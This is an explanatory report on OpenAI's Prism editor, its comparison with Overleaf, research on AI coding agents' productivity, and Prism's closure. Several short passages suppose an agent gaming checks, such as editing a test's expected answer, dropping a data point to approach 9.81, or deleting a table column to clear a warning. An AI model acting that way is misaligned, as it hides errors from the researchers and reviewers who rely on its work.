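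OpenAI planned to offer "more powerful AI features" through paid ChatGPT plans over time, but didn't name the features or give a date. In March 2025, Mueller had hoped that the company behind Crixet wouldn't start charging for anything important.

Prism offered unlimited collaborators, but some people couldn't edit shared projects. According to a later OpenAI help page, a link to a project let other people view it, but editing required a Prism account, and Prism wasn't open to current or former members of a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise workspace. An engineer whose company used ChatGPT Enterprise, for example, might be unable to edit a paper written with a university physicist. Overleaf's free plan allowed only one invited collaborator, but it didn't exclude people because of their employer's ChatGPT subscription.

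At launch OpenAI promised versions for Business, Enterprise and Education customers "soon", and later said on its help page that they would come "in the near future". It appears never to have released them. OpenAI's current page for scientists, *Accelerating scientific discovery*, doesn't list Prism.

OpenAI gave no public reason for the delay, but Prism lacked several things that large organizations tend to ask for. TechInformed noted at launch that OpenAI hadn't described any audit logs, data retention settings, or ways for administrators to enforce rules. According to the help page, Prism kept logs of requests for a period. OpenAI had not committed to a date for offering a mode that stored no text, or for keeping data only in the European Union. These gaps matter for unpublished research, particularly if a company hopes to patent it or a contract restricts where the data can go.

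Prism had no education version, so a university couldn't provide it to staff and students through a campus subscription, as it could with Overleaf. Researchers had to sign up with personal accounts and persuade their co-authors to do the same.

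## Prism and Overleaf compared in use

Two university librarians tried Prism within seven weeks of its launch. Aster Zhao of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology recommended it on 27 February in *Prism: A New AI LaTeX Editor for Academic Writing* (2026). But Seah (2026) of Singapore Management University struggled to decide who it was for in *Goodbye to Overleaf*.

One of their universities, in Hong Kong, had no Overleaf subscription, so its researchers were mostly choosing between two free editors. The other, in Singapore, already paid for Overleaf's Standard features, so Prism added less there.

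These and the other published trials are anecdotal. Each person picked a few tasks, tried them once or twice and judged the results alone. None reported giving the same tasks to Overleaf's AI tools, so the trials are better evidence of what Prism's AI could do than of how it compared with Overleaf's.

### Trials of Prism

Prism did well at repairing existing projects. Zhao imported one from Overleaf, found figures missing from the PDF, and restored them within seconds by clicking "Fix with AI". In *OpenAI PRISM* (2026), Ian Mulvany, who works for a scientific publisher, tried a harder case by uploading a master's thesis on supernovae from many years earlier, with some of its files missing. The model fixed the errors and the thesis compiled. Mulvany didn't say how the model handled the missing files, and the thesis would also have compiled if the model had just deleted the commands that load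 them.

The results for converting images were mixed. Zhao uploaded a picture of some equations, and Prism converted them correctly, keeping differences in notation such as bold letters and arrows for vectors. Zhao then asked it to convert and check some unbalanced handwritten chemical equations, and Prism corrected them.

S. Anand got much worse results on 29 January, two days after the launch, when converting an image of part of a paper. In *OpenAI Prism for LaTeX* (2026), Anand reported too many errors to list but still thought Prism useful for people experimenting rather than publishing. Prism used GPT-5.2 in both trials, so the images probably explain the difference. Part of a paper usually has text and layout to reproduce as well as formulas.

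Diagrams gave Seah the most trouble. Seah pasted in a screenshot of a three-dimensional plot and asked Prism to recreate it. Prism added the LaTeX package that the plot needed, but the file didn't compile. After some trial and error, Seah changed the color scheme from "jet" to "cool", which the original plot used. The plot then appeared, but with half its legend cut off. "Jet" is also a valid setting, and Seah never found out why the change worked.

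Seah considered many lines of the generated code redundant, though at least one addition was sensible. Prism had added a tiny constant to the denominator of the plotted function, x²y/(x⁴ + y²), which avoids dividing zero by zero at the origin. It had left out the figure's `\label`, which a screenshot doesn't show, so an author would have to add one before referring to the figure by number.

Seah next asked for an illustrated proof of Pythagoras's theorem. The figure had no letters at the triangle's corners and no right-angle marks, and the *c* for the hypotenuse was in a corner instead of beside the line. When Seah asked for the missing labels, Prism added too many. Two requests to move the *c* produced code that didn't compile, so Seah changed the coordinates by hand. A misplaced letter was also the only mistake anyone spotted in Weil's launch demonstration.

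Seah also compared two ways of coding a simple labeled triangle and called Prism's "inelegant and cumbersome". Much of the difference comes from how each one labels a side:

```latex
% Draw the line and its label together
\draw (A) -- node[below] {$a$} (B);

% Draw the line, then put a label at its midpoint
\draw (A) -- (B);
\node[below] at ($(A)!0.5!(B)$) {$a$};
```

Prism used the longer method. Seah estimated that a single drawing command would cut the code from 20 lines to fewer than ten, but the two versions in the article have 18 and 12 lines. Five of Prism's 18 lines are comments explaining the code, and another draws a right-angle mark that the shorter version lacks. This style may annoy an experienced author, as Seah expected, but a beginner can more easily find the line that places a particular label.

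Both librarians tested Prism's literature search, and neither found an invented reference. Zhao used an agent, newly added to Prism, that could search for papers and update the project step by step, with the author approving each change. It found five relevant articles that the paper didn't yet cite, all with correct links and accurate bibliography entries, but it wrote only two sentences to cover all five. Most of its suggestions were open-access papers and preprints, so Zhao advised against using it as the main way to search the literature.

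Seah ran the same search twice on the same document. On the topic both searches covered, they had only Euclid's *Elements* in common. The list changed again when Prism wrote the bibliography file, and a book from the first search disappeared. An author who runs such a search once therefore can't know what another run would have found. Seah also had trouble checking two of the works because they weren't open access.

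Zhao concluded that Prism was "well worth a try" for anyone who wanted a free editor with collaboration and AI. But Zhao warned that users should check the AI's output and be careful about uploading sensitive or unpublished work, and that Prism might not stay free. Researchers in Hong Kong also needed a VPN to reach Prism.

Seah saw the value of free collaboration and unlimited compiling, but found that the features most useful to beginners only partly worked. This is a serious weakness, because the people who most need Prism to make a diagram are those who can't write TikZ, and they are the least able to fix a bad one. Seah also missed Overleaf's visual editor and its palette of mathematical symbols. The visual editor matters a lot to some people. On Hacker News, crazygringo wrote that they could program in plain text but couldn't write prose that way, and needed "the italics to look like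 italics".

Other users also compared Prism with the tools they already had. The researcher whom InfoQ quoted was drawn to its free collaboration, not its AI. In *OpenAI's Prism*, a thread on a forum for users of writing software, one contributor thought Prism looked like a step up from Overleaf for colleagues who used LaTeX, but doubted that it could handle complex figures generated from data.

### Features in spring 2026

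The table compares the two products before Overleaf's summer changes. The Overleaf entries come mainly from the company's *Simple pricing for individuals and teams*, as it stood on 17 May, and its list of plan limits. Many of the Prism entries come from OpenAI's help page from about the same time. The month after each entry shows when the information dates from, and the year is 2026 unless the table gives another.

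| | Prism | Overleaf |
|---|---|---|
| People an owner can invite to each project | Unlimited (January) | 1 on the free plan, 10 on Student and Standard, unlimited on Pro (May) |
| Longest compile | No limit (March) | 10 seconds free (from September 2025), 240 seconds paid (May) |
| Version history | Yes (about May) | Last 24 hours free, full history paid (May) |
| Git | No, but planned (about May) | Paid plans (May) |
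| Reference managers | Zotero, personal libraries only (about May) | Zotero, Mendeley and Papers on paid plans (May) |
| Templates | A simple starting file (February); others on request to the AI (March) | A library on every plan (May) |
| Package support | Many common packages; rare or old ones could fail (about May) | The yearly TeX Live collection, 2025 edition (until August) |
| AI | GPT-5.2 (January), then Codex and GPT-5.3 (March) | Paid add-on (March); 5 or 10 uses a day, or no fixed limit on Pro (May) |
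| Price | Free (January) | Free, or $21 a month or $199 a year for Standard (May) |
| Self-hosting | No, cloud service only (January) | Server Pro for organizations (May); free Community Edition |

Two of these entries differ from Seah's comparison. Seah listed no version history for Prism in March, but OpenAI's help page mentions one, so either OpenAI added it later or Seah missed it. Seah also described Overleaf's AI as a separate purchase, which was correct in March. Overleaf's plans page listed AI allowances for every plan in mid-May, though Overleaf didn't announce the change until 2 July.

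Both librarians wrote that Overleaf couldn't turn an image into LaTeX. Overleaf's current documentation lists tools that do this for equations and tables, though not for diagrams.

Prism's lack of Git support mattered most to authors who wanted to work on their own computers, for example with a coding agent. They had to export a ZIP file and upload it again afterwards. Research groups also couldn't connect a shared Zotero library to Prism.

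Prism also had trouble saving people's work. According to OpenAI, some users reopened projects and found that files had reverted or disappeared, because an outside company's saving service couldn't keep up with "a usage spike". OpenAI moved saving to its own system and began making backups about every ten minutes. Reliability probably matters more to someone writing a thesis than how neatly the AI codes a diagram, but none of the trials ran long enough to test it.

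### Confidentiality and training

OpenAI ran Prism, so it held the whole of an unpublished manuscript even if the author never used the AI. Text from an Overleaf project reaches OpenAI only when someone uses a feature that sends it there, and the amount depends on the feature.

According to Overleaf's *Your research isn't a training set*, the company doesn't train its models on users' work unless they opt in. It also promises to warn users and give them a choice before any feature sends their work to another company's model. In practice, Overleaf asks users to accept its AI terms the first time they use such a feature, and that acceptance covers all the others. Someone who accepts the terms to fix a missing brace won't be asked again before the assistant sends a page of unpublished results to another company's model.

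Users can switch the AI off in their account settings, and administrators can block it for a whole institution. The personal setting doesn't appear to prevent a co-author from using AI on the same paper.

OpenAI told Prism users that they had "full control" over whether it used their data to improve its models, but its help page didn't specify whether training was on or off by default. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company doesn't train on data from its business products or its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) unless the customer opts in. Prism was open only to personal accounts, which this policy doesn't cover. Authors who wanted to keep a manuscript out of training therefore needed to check their settings.

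Overleaf probably uses OpenAI's models through the API. If so, text that Overleaf users sent to OpenAI was more clearly protected from use in training than text written in Prism, OpenAI's own editor.

A company that promises not to train on a paper may still keep it. OpenAI said it kept logs of Prism requests to improve the product.

### The argument that OpenAI wanted the data

Some observers thought OpenAI launched Prism to collect data. The essay *Prism: OpenAI's Play for Scientific Cognition* (2026) argues that OpenAI could collect finished papers from public archives without a LaTeX editor. But those archives don't record how researchers get to the finished version.

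Suppose an author asks Prism to explain why a stone falls more slowly in air. The author rejects the first answer, rewords the request, then keeps one of the second answer's two sentences and rewrites the other. The rewording suggests that the model misunderstood, and the choice between the sentences shows which claim an expert preferred. Developers can train a model on such preferences, many of which Prism's Keep and Undo buttons would have recorded.

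OpenAI's terms permitted this, at least for users who allowed training, but that doesn't show it was the purpose, and the essay offers no evidence from inside the company. Other facts fit the theory less well. OpenAI said it would extend Prism to business and university customers, and its policy is not to train on business customers' data by default. It also already had millions of ChatGPT conversations a week about advanced science, with plenty of rejected answers and reworded questions. Prism could have added the link between such exchanges and a paper's final text. That may have been a welcome benefit, but it's hard to believe OpenAI built the editor mainly for that and then closed it within a year.

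### Predictions about Overleaf

Overleaf is still running and OpenAI is about to close Prism, contrary to a prediction at the launch that Prism would kill Overleaf. Overleaf continued to release new features through the autumn, and it advertised over 25 million users in July 2026 and over 30 million by November. These are round figures from marketing pages, so the increase may mean only that someone updated the page. They also don't measure how many people used Prism alongside Overleaf.

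Overleaf's prices also suggest that it felt little pressure. Between May and November, it raised the monthly price of its Standard plan from $21 to $25 and of its Student plan from $10 to $13, but left the yearly prices unchanged. Overleaf would probably have been more cautious if it had been losing many subscribers to a free rival. However, most Overleaf users weren't subscribers, and those who had never paid had the most reason to try Prism.

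Smaller competitors may have had more to fear from Prism than Overleaf did. A developer on Hacker News wrote that their team had spent eight months building nearly the same product and "might just have to sunset it".

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any usage figures for Prism, such as the number of users, projects or compiled papers. The only hint is the spike that overloaded its saving service, but OpenAI didn't say when the spike happened or how large it was. Public information therefore doesn't show whether Prism failed to attract researchers or attracted a fair number and closed anyway.

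Mulvany had expected Overleaf to survive if it executed well. On 16 February, Mulvany argued that productive researchers have spent years adjusting their tools, so it would be easier to bring a language model to their workspace than to move them to a new one. Prism also worked only with LaTeX, which Mulvany estimated is the source format of well under 35% of papers. Overleaf also had paying customers and connections to journals' submission systems. Mulvany thought OpenAI could match these advantages, but that a small team interested in AI might not want to do the dull work involved.

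Mulvany also listed signs to watch for, including a version of Prism outside the browser within two months. OpenAI doesn't seem to have released one, but in April WIRED reported a plan to bring Prism's capabilities into the desktop Codex app, according to *OpenAI science division lasted 7 months before Codex won*. Other signs were support for Word or Google Docs and a connection to a publisher or submission system, but OpenAI's July list of Prism's features included none of these.

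The move to Codex fits Mulvany's argument because a coding agent can work on files where the researcher already keeps them. Overleaf's assistant fits it too, because it added AI to an editor people already used. But without usage figures, neither case proves that researchers refused to move. Codex is also a new workspace for someone who has only written in a browser.

Researchers can also change tools quickly when a whole group benefits, as Overleaf's history shows. Another Hacker News commenter, radioactivist, recalled that academics in their field had gone from emailing drafts to putting everything on Overleaf "fairly quickly". Those groups had been merging drafts by hand, whereas most groups that might have moved to Prism already had a shared editor.

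## Codex and Claude Code in software development

Programmers had also changed their tools quickly, and OpenAI had forecast a similar change in science when it launched Prism. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes Prism for AI-Fueled Scientific Research* reports that Weil put it more strongly on LinkedIn, writing that 2026 would be for AI in science "what 2025 was for AI in software engineering." Researchers have since studied the forecast's premise about software in some detail.

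### Editors and agents

Weil told Latent Space that better models had caused part of the speedup in software, but he gave more weight to building AI into programmers' tools. OpenAI's executives compared Prism to the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf, according to the news site Storyboard18, whereas Engadget had compared it to the agents Claude Code and Codex. Programmers got these two kinds of tool at different times, so it matters which kind the forecast was about.

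*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives a short history of AI coding tools. In June 2022 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, which suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. ChatGPT came out that November, and programmers soon used it to explain code and find bugs. In September 2023 Copilot and Cursor put a chatbot inside the editor and gave it direct access to the project's files, which removed much of the copying and pasting.

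Agents came later, and some were built into editors before Claude Code appeared. Cursor and Windsurf both had one by November 2024, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Anthropic announced Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, alongside its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). OpenAI released Codex as a command-line tool in April 2025 and as a cloud service in May.

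At launch, Prism most resembled the editors of late 2023, though with a far better model. But the big change for programmers in 2025 was the arrival of agents.

### How an agent fixes a bug

A language model only produces text. Claude Code and Codex each pair a model with a program that acts on its text. The model writes a command, such as one to open a file, and the program runs it and adds the result to the model's context. The model then writes the next command.

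Suppose a team is building a simulation of falling stones, and one function has a mistake in it:

```python
G = 10  # meters per second squared, rounded

def fall_distance(t):
    return 0.5 * G * t * 2
```

In the programming language Python, `t * 2` means twice *t* and `t ** 2` means *t* squared, so the programmer has left out an asterisk. Teams catch mistakes like this with tests, which are short programs that run part of the software and compare the result with the right answer:

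```python
def test_three_seconds():
    assert fall_distance(3) == 45
```

A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing test, and the work might go like this:

1. The agent runs the test and reads the error. The test expected 45, but the function returned 30.
2. It searches the project for `fall_distance` and opens the file that contains it.
3. It changes `t * 2` to `t ** 2`.
4. It runs all the project's tests. The first one now passes, but another fails, because someone had adjusted a different part of the simulation to fit the wrong distances.
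5. It reads the new error, corrects that part as well and runs the tests again. This time they all pass.
6. It submits both edits as a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the shared version of the project. A colleague reads the diff and either accepts it or asks for more work.

With only a chatbot in the editor, the programmer would have had to run the tests and ask for the second fix.

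Passing the tests doesn't prove that the code is right. If the team had tested the function at two seconds instead of three, the code would have passed despite the bug, because 2 × 2 and 2² are both 4. An agent could also make the test pass by changing the expected answer from 45 to 30. This is one reason teams review code that has already passed its tests. Even so, a test gives an agent some information about whether the content is correct, which a LaTeX compiler doesn't.

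Demirer and colleagues call a coding agent "sync" when the programmer watches it and approves changes along the way, and "async" when the programmer hands over a task and comes back to a finished pull request. Claude Code and Codex can work either way. GitHub introduced its own async agent on 19 May 2025. A programmer assigns it a bug report as they would to a colleague, and it does the work on a machine in the cloud.

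### Two trials that tried to measure the speedup

It's hard to tell how much these tools help by comparing users with non-users, since keen users may have been more productive to begin with. Randomized trials avoid this problem, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has run two.

METR ran the first study between February and June 2025, when Claude Code was new and participants mostly used AI editors such as Cursor. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster.

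That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. AI cut the average time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but neither estimate is precise enough to rule out no effect.

METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had prohibited AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

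METR concluded in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that newer models did speed developers up materially, but that its method for measuring the speedup had become unreliable.

Asking people directly has problems too. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own trial had measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025. The survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed, so both results could be right. Still, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how far the developers in the first trial had misjudged their own speed.

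### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

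The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of the company's pull requests carried a label attributing them to AI.

Some of the increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues took the change in each developer's output after they started using AI and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 at the level of use the company had reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used the tools, and most of the gain came later, as they used them more.

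The direction of this effect is more certain than its size. Two other methods, which compare developers who have started using AI with only those who haven't yet, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI use.

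People may also game a public target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't just splitting the same work into more pull requests. They also worked about one more day a month, but that accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. The developers probably did get more work done, though these checks don't measure how valuable the extra code was.

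The company was close to an ideal place to try this, because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and many of its projects were new. AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The weaker result in older projects fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on mature projects. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost of AI per pull request rose more than tenfold.

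All this code also needed review. The company's total pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers rose by half. The table shows how the company coped.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without any comment, both before and after. AI-labeled pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size.

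The lighter review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-labeled work with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture undiscovered flaws, or code that works today but will be hard to change in two years.

Engineers elsewhere have described a similar shift. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) reports on two surveys of professional software engineers, conducted six months apart, with 95 engineers answering both. In these surveys, 82% of participants reported spending less time writing code, and the focus of their work had moved from creating code toward verifying it.

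At Prism's launch, Weil acknowledged that scientists had concerns about "volume, quality and trust" as AI became more capable. According to Engadget, he said the right response was to integrate AI into scientific workflows in ways that kept researchers in control. The software company's experience is a warning about this, because it had integrated AI thoroughly into its workflow and people ended up reading a smaller share of the output.

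### From more code to finished software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. Demirer and colleagues measured the path from lines of code to a release, a version packaged for other people to use. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining public activity with internal usage records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one who never did, using the second developer's figures from exactly a year earlier. The gap matters because by 2025 many people who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately. The table gives the average increase in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after a developer took up each kind of tool.

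| | Autocomplete | Sync agent | Async agent | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | about 30% |

The gains are much smaller toward the bottom of the table. Part of the increase in lines may come from agents writing wordier code, but that wouldn't explain why commits rose so much more than releases.

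The last column is a rough total that adds an estimate for people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022 to estimates for people who took up agents in 2025. The percentages are averages across individuals, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who write most of the code.

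Developers who took up Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Those who took up Codex made 94% more commits themselves, but their releases hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues caution that the difference between the tools may reflect who chose each one. They suggest that Claude Code, which people mainly use from a command line, may have attracted more sophisticated programmers.

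Developers might also adopt a new tool just as they are about to get busy. To check for this, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted Docker made about 23% more commits in the long run, so this timing could explain some of the effect of agents but not most of it.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much as before, and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage produces *G* times as much. With the values that best fit their data on autocomplete, the formula is:

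*G* = (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 measures how strongly a stage depends on the output of the previous one. The power of −3 comes from an estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. If the amount of code doubles, the next stage produces 1.43 times as much. If it grows tenfold, the next stage produces 1.59 times as much, and even unlimited code would barely raise that figure. The same loss recurs at each later stage.

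This simplified model assumes that every stage works in the same way. Agents did better at the middle stages than expected under this model because they also help with those stages directly. An async agent, for example, opens pull requests itself. The bottleneck may therefore move closer to the finished product as agents improve. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggested that companies use smaller teams and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software.

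More software did reach the public. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 appeared in April 2026. But total use of new apps didn't rise. The number of ratings that each month's new iPhone apps received in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

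Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't have the time to find and try them. They also couldn't measure software that companies build for their own use, where AI may have helped more. They warn that their figures may not apply to other fields, because generative AI has advanced furthest in software.

### Better models or a better workflow

OpenAI was right that AI changed software development in 2025. The monthly numbers of merged pull requests and new projects on GitHub had grown fairly steadily since 2019, then rose well above that trend from early 2025.

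The timing of the jump in the GitHub totals doesn't fit well with Weil's emphasis on workflow, at least if that means a chatbot in the editor. Programmers had been able to use one since September 2023, but the totals showed no comparable jump in the following year and rose sharply only when agents arrived. The models also improved over the same months, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether agents or better models mattered more.

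Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The developers' extra output fell at first and then leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after the company released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. People who took up Copilot's autocomplete in 2022 saw no such growth, and the model behind it didn't change during the period studied. The researchers concluded that the gains from sync agents grew mainly because the models improved, not because developers had more practice. Anthropic was also updating Claude Code itself during 2025, which could account for some of the rise.

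He and colleagues found that gains grew as developers used the tools more, but they can't tell from their data whether this came from practice or from better models. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, because AI use was rising steeply across the company the whole time.

Neither group tested Weil's claim directly. Demirer and colleagues left chatbots out of their analysis because people use them on many sites and for purposes besides coding. The sync agents in their data raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did, but that compares models from 2025 with one from 2022. A proper test would give the same model to several groups of programmers, with one group using it in a separate chat window and the others using it in an editor or as an agent.

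Without that test, the most plausible explanation is that agents needed both a capable model and a way to run the software's tests. Even a good model depends on a person to report each failure if it can't run the tests, and a weak model that can run them may keep trying repairs that don't work. By 2025 models had become good enough for programmers to leave more of the testing and repair to an agent, and this became more useful as the models improved further.

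## Codex added to Prism, then chosen to replace it

On 4 March 2026, five weeks after launching Prism, OpenAI built the command-line version of Codex into the editor and replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.3. According to Neowin, Prism could now run code, compile large projects, analyze data and generate figures. It could also run "compile -> inspect -> revise" loops automatically. OpenAI included all this in free accounts.

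### Data and figures in the editor

Suppose the author of the paper on falling bodies has timed two real stones and saved the heights and times in a file called `drops.csv`. After the upgrade, the author could upload the file and ask for an estimate of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, with a plot. Codex might write and run a script like this one:

```python
import numpy as np
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt

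height, time = np.loadtxt("drops.csv", delimiter=",", unpack=True)
g = 2 * np.sum(height * time**2) / np.sum(time**4)
print(f"g = {g:.2f}")

plt.plot(time**2, height, "o")
plt.xlabel("time squared (s$^2$)")
plt.ylabel("height (m)")
plt.savefig("drops.pdf")
```

The line that begins with `g =` finds the value of *g* for which the paper's equation, *d* = ½*gt*², best fits the measurements. If one stone fell 5 meters in 1.04 seconds and the other fell 20 meters in 2.09, the script prints 9.16. Codex could then add the plot and the number to the paper. If the author timed a third stone, rerunning the script would update both.

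The accepted value of *g* is about 9.81, so the author has to work out why the estimate is low. Air resistance or stopping the watch late would lower it. An agent told to get closer to 9.81 might leave out a measurement, and the author would only find out by reading the script.

The upgrade also let Prism work on a task for longer. Neowin credited this partly to better compaction, in which the program replaces the older part of a long session with a summary so that the model's context doesn't fill up. The summary can leave things out, which might include an instruction from an hour earlier, such as "leave the appendix alone".

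### Compile, inspect, revise

Now suppose the author adds the two measurements to the paper as a table, and mistypes the equation's label in the sentence that introduces it:

```latex
Table \ref{tab:drops} compares measured times with Equation \ref{eq:fal}.
\begin{table}
  \caption{Falling stones} \label{tab:drops}
  \begin{tabular}{llll}
    Height (m) & Measured time (s) & Calculated time (s) & Release \\
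    5.0  & 1.04 & 1.01 & By hand, from a second-floor window \\
    20.0 & 2.09 & 2.02 & By hand, from the roof \\
  \end{tabular}
\end{table}
```

The author asks Prism to fix the layout and the references, and the work might go like this:

1. **Compile.** The compiler produces a PDF, so an agent that only checked for a PDF would stop here. But the page says "Equation ??", and the table runs into the margin.
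2. **Inspect.** Codex reads the log and finds two warnings:

```text
LaTeX Warning: Reference `eq:fal' on page 1 undefined on input line 10.
Overfull \hbox (80.4pt too wide) in paragraph at lines 13--18
```

3. **Revise.** Codex searches the paper for similar labels, finds `eq:fall` and corrects the reference. The second warning means that the table is 80 points too wide, which is a little over an inch. Codex changes `{llll}` to `{lllp{2.5cm}}`, which limits the last column to 2.5 centimeters and wraps the text inside it.
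4. **Compile again.** The sentence now says "Equation 1" and the table fits. The log has a new warning, `Underfull \hbox`, because the words in the narrow column are widely spaced.
5. **Inspect again.** The column looks a little loose but is easy to read. Codex can stop, or align the column's text to the left and compile once more.

In January, the author would have had to compile the paper after each change and ask for the next one. Now the author can wait for the loop to finish and review two changed lines.

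Checking the log isn't enough to judge the fix. Codex could also have removed the width warning by shrinking the table to about four-fifths of its size, which would make the text harder to read, or by deleting the "Release" column. An agent that looks at the page can see that the text is too small, but it can't tell from the page whether readers need to know how the author released the stones.

Codex could also point the reference to the wrong equation. If the paper had a second equation that included air resistance, labeled `eq:fall-air`, either label would produce an equation number and clear the warning. Codex would have to recalculate a time from the table to find out which equation the author had used.

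An OpenAI spokesperson told Neowin that the upgrade left researchers in "full control over their work". Researchers could undo what Codex did, but they had less chance to stop a bad decision before it affected the next one.

### From the reorganization to the closing date

On 17 April, six weeks after the upgrade, Kevin Weil announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported that Bill Peebles, who ran the company's AI video app, Sora, was also leaving. OpenAI was splitting Weil's division, OpenAI for Science, among its other research teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, citing The Information, reported that Prism and its staff would move to Codex.

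This didn't yet mean that Prism would close. The Decoder described a plan to combine Prism, OpenAI's web browser Atlas and other apps in a single "super app", and WIRED reported that Prism's capabilities would go into the Codex desktop app. A user could reasonably have expected to keep the same editor inside another app.

In *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a post on OpenAI's forum apparently from May, a Linux user wrote that they had learned OpenAI was planning to end Prism. Around the same time, OpenAI's help page still explained how to move projects from Overleaf to Prism and described a Git connection as "a high-priority upcoming development project". The page may have been out of date, but it gave research groups a reason to move papers to Prism when OpenAI was already preparing to withdraw it.

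Prism will close on 1 January 2027, a little over 11 months after its launch. The date was public by 4 November, when 窓の杜 reported it. Anyone who learned of it then had about eight weeks to export their work before OpenAI deletes it.

OpenAI also retired Atlas and Sora in 2026, and left users to move much of their data themselves. On its help page about the change, OpenAI told Atlas users to save important pages before 9 August because their browsing history wouldn't transfer automatically. It recommended that Sora users export everything as soon as possible, and didn't promise a final export period before permanently deleting their data.

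### Why OpenAI closed Prism

OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a public reason for closing Prism. In April, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was moving the work of its whole science division into the groups that develop its models, products and infrastructure (Quartz, 2026). That explains why Prism's staff changed teams, but not why OpenAI closed Prism, since the Codex team could have kept the editor running.

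OpenAI was also cutting products that spring. In March it announced that it would close Sora, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* linked the decision to scarce computing power and a possible stock market listing. The week before, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, had told staff to pause "side quests" and focus on coding and business users. According to The Decoder, OpenAI wanted to regain ground from Anthropic.

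Prism didn't fit these priorities well. It was free, it served academics more than programmers, and people with ChatGPT business accounts couldn't use it. But no public statement shows that Simo or anyone else at OpenAI considered it a side quest.

There is no public figure for Prism's cost either. Sora used about $1 million of computing a day, according to a TechCrunch report that Quartz cited. Prism probably cost far less, because generating video takes much more computing than editing text. The March upgrade must have made Prism more expensive, since a long Codex task uses a model many times and OpenAI gave it to users who paid nothing. Adding Codex was an odd decision if cost was already a serious worry.

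The closure isn't good evidence that few people used Prism. OpenAI also closed Sora, which had briefly reached the top of Apple's App Store. Low use would have made Prism easier to drop, but OpenAI might still have closed it if it had many users who didn't pay.

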